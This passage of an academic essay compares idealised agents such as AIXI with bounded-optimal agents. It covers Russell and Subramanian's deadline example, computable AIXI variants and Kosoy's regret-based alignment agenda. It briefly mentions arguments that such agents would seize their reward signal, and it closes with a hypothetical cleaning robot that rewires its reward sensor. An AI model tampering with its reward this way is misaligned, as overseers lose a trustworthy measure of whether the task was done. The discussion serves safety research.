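In game theory, a theory of players with unlimited reasoning power can give the wrong prediction about players with limited memory. Suppose two unlimited players play the prisoner's dilemma for exactly 100 rounds. Each will defect in the last round, since the other can't retaliate afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and so on back to the first round. But in 1985 Abraham Neyman showed that players with limited memory can sustain an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, provided that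 their number of memory states doesn't grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Within that range, players with more memory can still cooperate.

### Bounded optimality

Another response is to build the limits into the ideal. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, begin with the usual definition of a perfectly rational agent, which is the rule f that maximises

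V(f, **E**).

Here f assigns an action to every history of percepts, and V is the expected utility over a set of environments **E** with known probabilities. AIXI fits this definition if the probabilities come from a universal prior. A bounded-optimal agent instead runs the program l that maximises

V(l, M, **E**),

where l must be a program that a particular machine M can run. The first definition compares every possible way of acting, while the second compares only programs and includes the effects of the time they take. Their example is chess with a clock. A program that searches the whole tree would eventually find a perfect move, but it would lose on time.

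Russell and Subramanian use a smaller example with three procedures for choosing an action. Each procedure's quality is the expected reward if its recommended action could be taken at once. An agent that hasn't finished any procedure by the deadline gets nothing.

| Procedure | Time needed | Quality | Value if the deadline is at 6 seconds | Value if the deadline is random, between 0 and 10 seconds |
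|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |

With a random deadline, the medium procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other procedure or sequence of procedures does better in either case, although some sequences do equally well with a random deadline. The medium procedure is therefore bounded-optimal on this machine.

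Suppose the best possible action is worth 1. Once AIXI has learned the task, it takes that action immediately, because its definition assumes that choosing takes no time. No program on this machine can do the same, and a program that first tried to work out AIXI's action would miss the deadline and score 0. AIXI therefore sets an upper limit of 1, but knowing that limit doesn't help us choose among the three procedures. If we ranked them by how close their answers come to AIXI's, we would choose the slow procedure, which is worse than the medium one in both columns.

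On a machine twice as fast, the slow procedure takes 3.5 seconds. It then becomes the best of the three, with a value of 0.7 for the fixed deadline and about 0.46 for the random one. Bounded optimality therefore depends on the hardware, which makes general theorems hard to prove.

Russell and Subramanian reduce this problem with a looser standard, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well in every sufficiently complex environment as any program does on the original machine. They handle an unknown deadline by having the agent run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, keeping the best answer so far. In the example, reaching the slow procedure's answer takes up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine. A machine four times faster takes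 at most 3.75 seconds, which is less time than the original machine needs to run the slow procedure alone.

The definition is much easier to state than to apply to realistic tasks. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^67,108,864 possible programs, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't yet name the best one for chess. The definition also needs probabilities for the environments, so using it still requires choosing a prior. Wang objects that it still treats the agent as choosing from a given set of programs. He wants a system that builds a new solution for each problem under unpredictable time pressure.

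### Ideals closer to what people can build

Muehlhauser and Hibbard want to keep the safety arguments but drop the uncomputable agent. They borrow the term "exploratory engineering" from Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of devices that known physical laws allow but nobody can build yet. For example, Richard Feynman argued in 1959 that physics would allow people to write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area.

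AIXI doesn't qualify as exploratory engineering, because no physical computer could run it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore use computable variants that assume the environment contains only a finite amount of information. They say the results about seizing the reward signal don't depend on infinite computation.

Restricting an argument to computable agents is a useful check that its conclusion doesn't depend on solving the halting problem. But a computable agent can still be unrealistic, since it may need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. The comparison with Feynman is also imperfect, because he relied on well-tested laws of physics, whereas arguments about AIXI-like agents rely on a guess about how future AI systems will work.

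In *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018), Vanessa Kosoy proposed looking for guarantees that many different algorithms could meet, instead of asking how closely a system resembles one ideal agent. A typical guarantee limits the agent's regret, which is how much less reward it gets than if it had used the best policy for its environment from the start. She also aims for algorithms that run in a reasonable time.

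Irreversible mistakes make guarantees like this hard to get, because the agent may make one before it has learned to avoid them. In Kosoy's *delegative* reinforcement learning, the agent can let a human adviser choose an action. If the adviser never makes an irreversible mistake and has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent can learn which actions are safe, and its average regret can become small even though it asks for advice less and less often.

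Another obstacle is that the real world may be too complicated to appear among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for this case. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified, for example "every second bit is 0, and the other bits could be anything". Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case. The agent can therefore use the predictable bits even if a process it could never model produces the others.

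Kosoy's programme has a clearer connection to practical systems than AIXI does, because researchers can prove how much data and time an algorithm needs. But proving such theorems for agents as capable as a modern language model is still a distant goal. Most results so far either cover much simpler settings or don't account for the computation required.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a model predicts better because it is closer to Solomonoff induction, a laboratory would have to fix a universal machine and a measure of distance in advance, and compare models that used the same amount of data and computing. Among the networks trained on random programs, the larger ones predicted better, but this doesn't settle whether closeness to Solomonoff induction was the reason, because larger networks do better on most tasks.

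A fairer experiment would train identical networks on the same number of symbols. Some would learn from the output of random programs limited to 100 steps, and others from the output of programs limited to 1,000 or 10,000 steps, which better approximates Solomonoff's prior. A control group would learn from equally varied data from another source. Researchers would test all the networks on text, sound and scientific measurements. If the networks trained on longer-running programs consistently did best, that would be good evidence that approaching the ideal helps. If the control group did equally well, the variety of the data would be a simpler explanation for the results.

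In their work on bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of reading programs performed about 7% better than the best single program, without any extra computing power. The model was simple, and they knew how accurate and how fast each program was, which designers of more general systems usually don't know.

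An experiment with agents would also need a measure of success that the agents can't tamper with. A cleaning robot that rewires its reward sensor behaves more like AIXI than one that keeps cleaning, and it gets more reward. Its owner would therefore have to check whether the floor is clean instead of relying on the reward.
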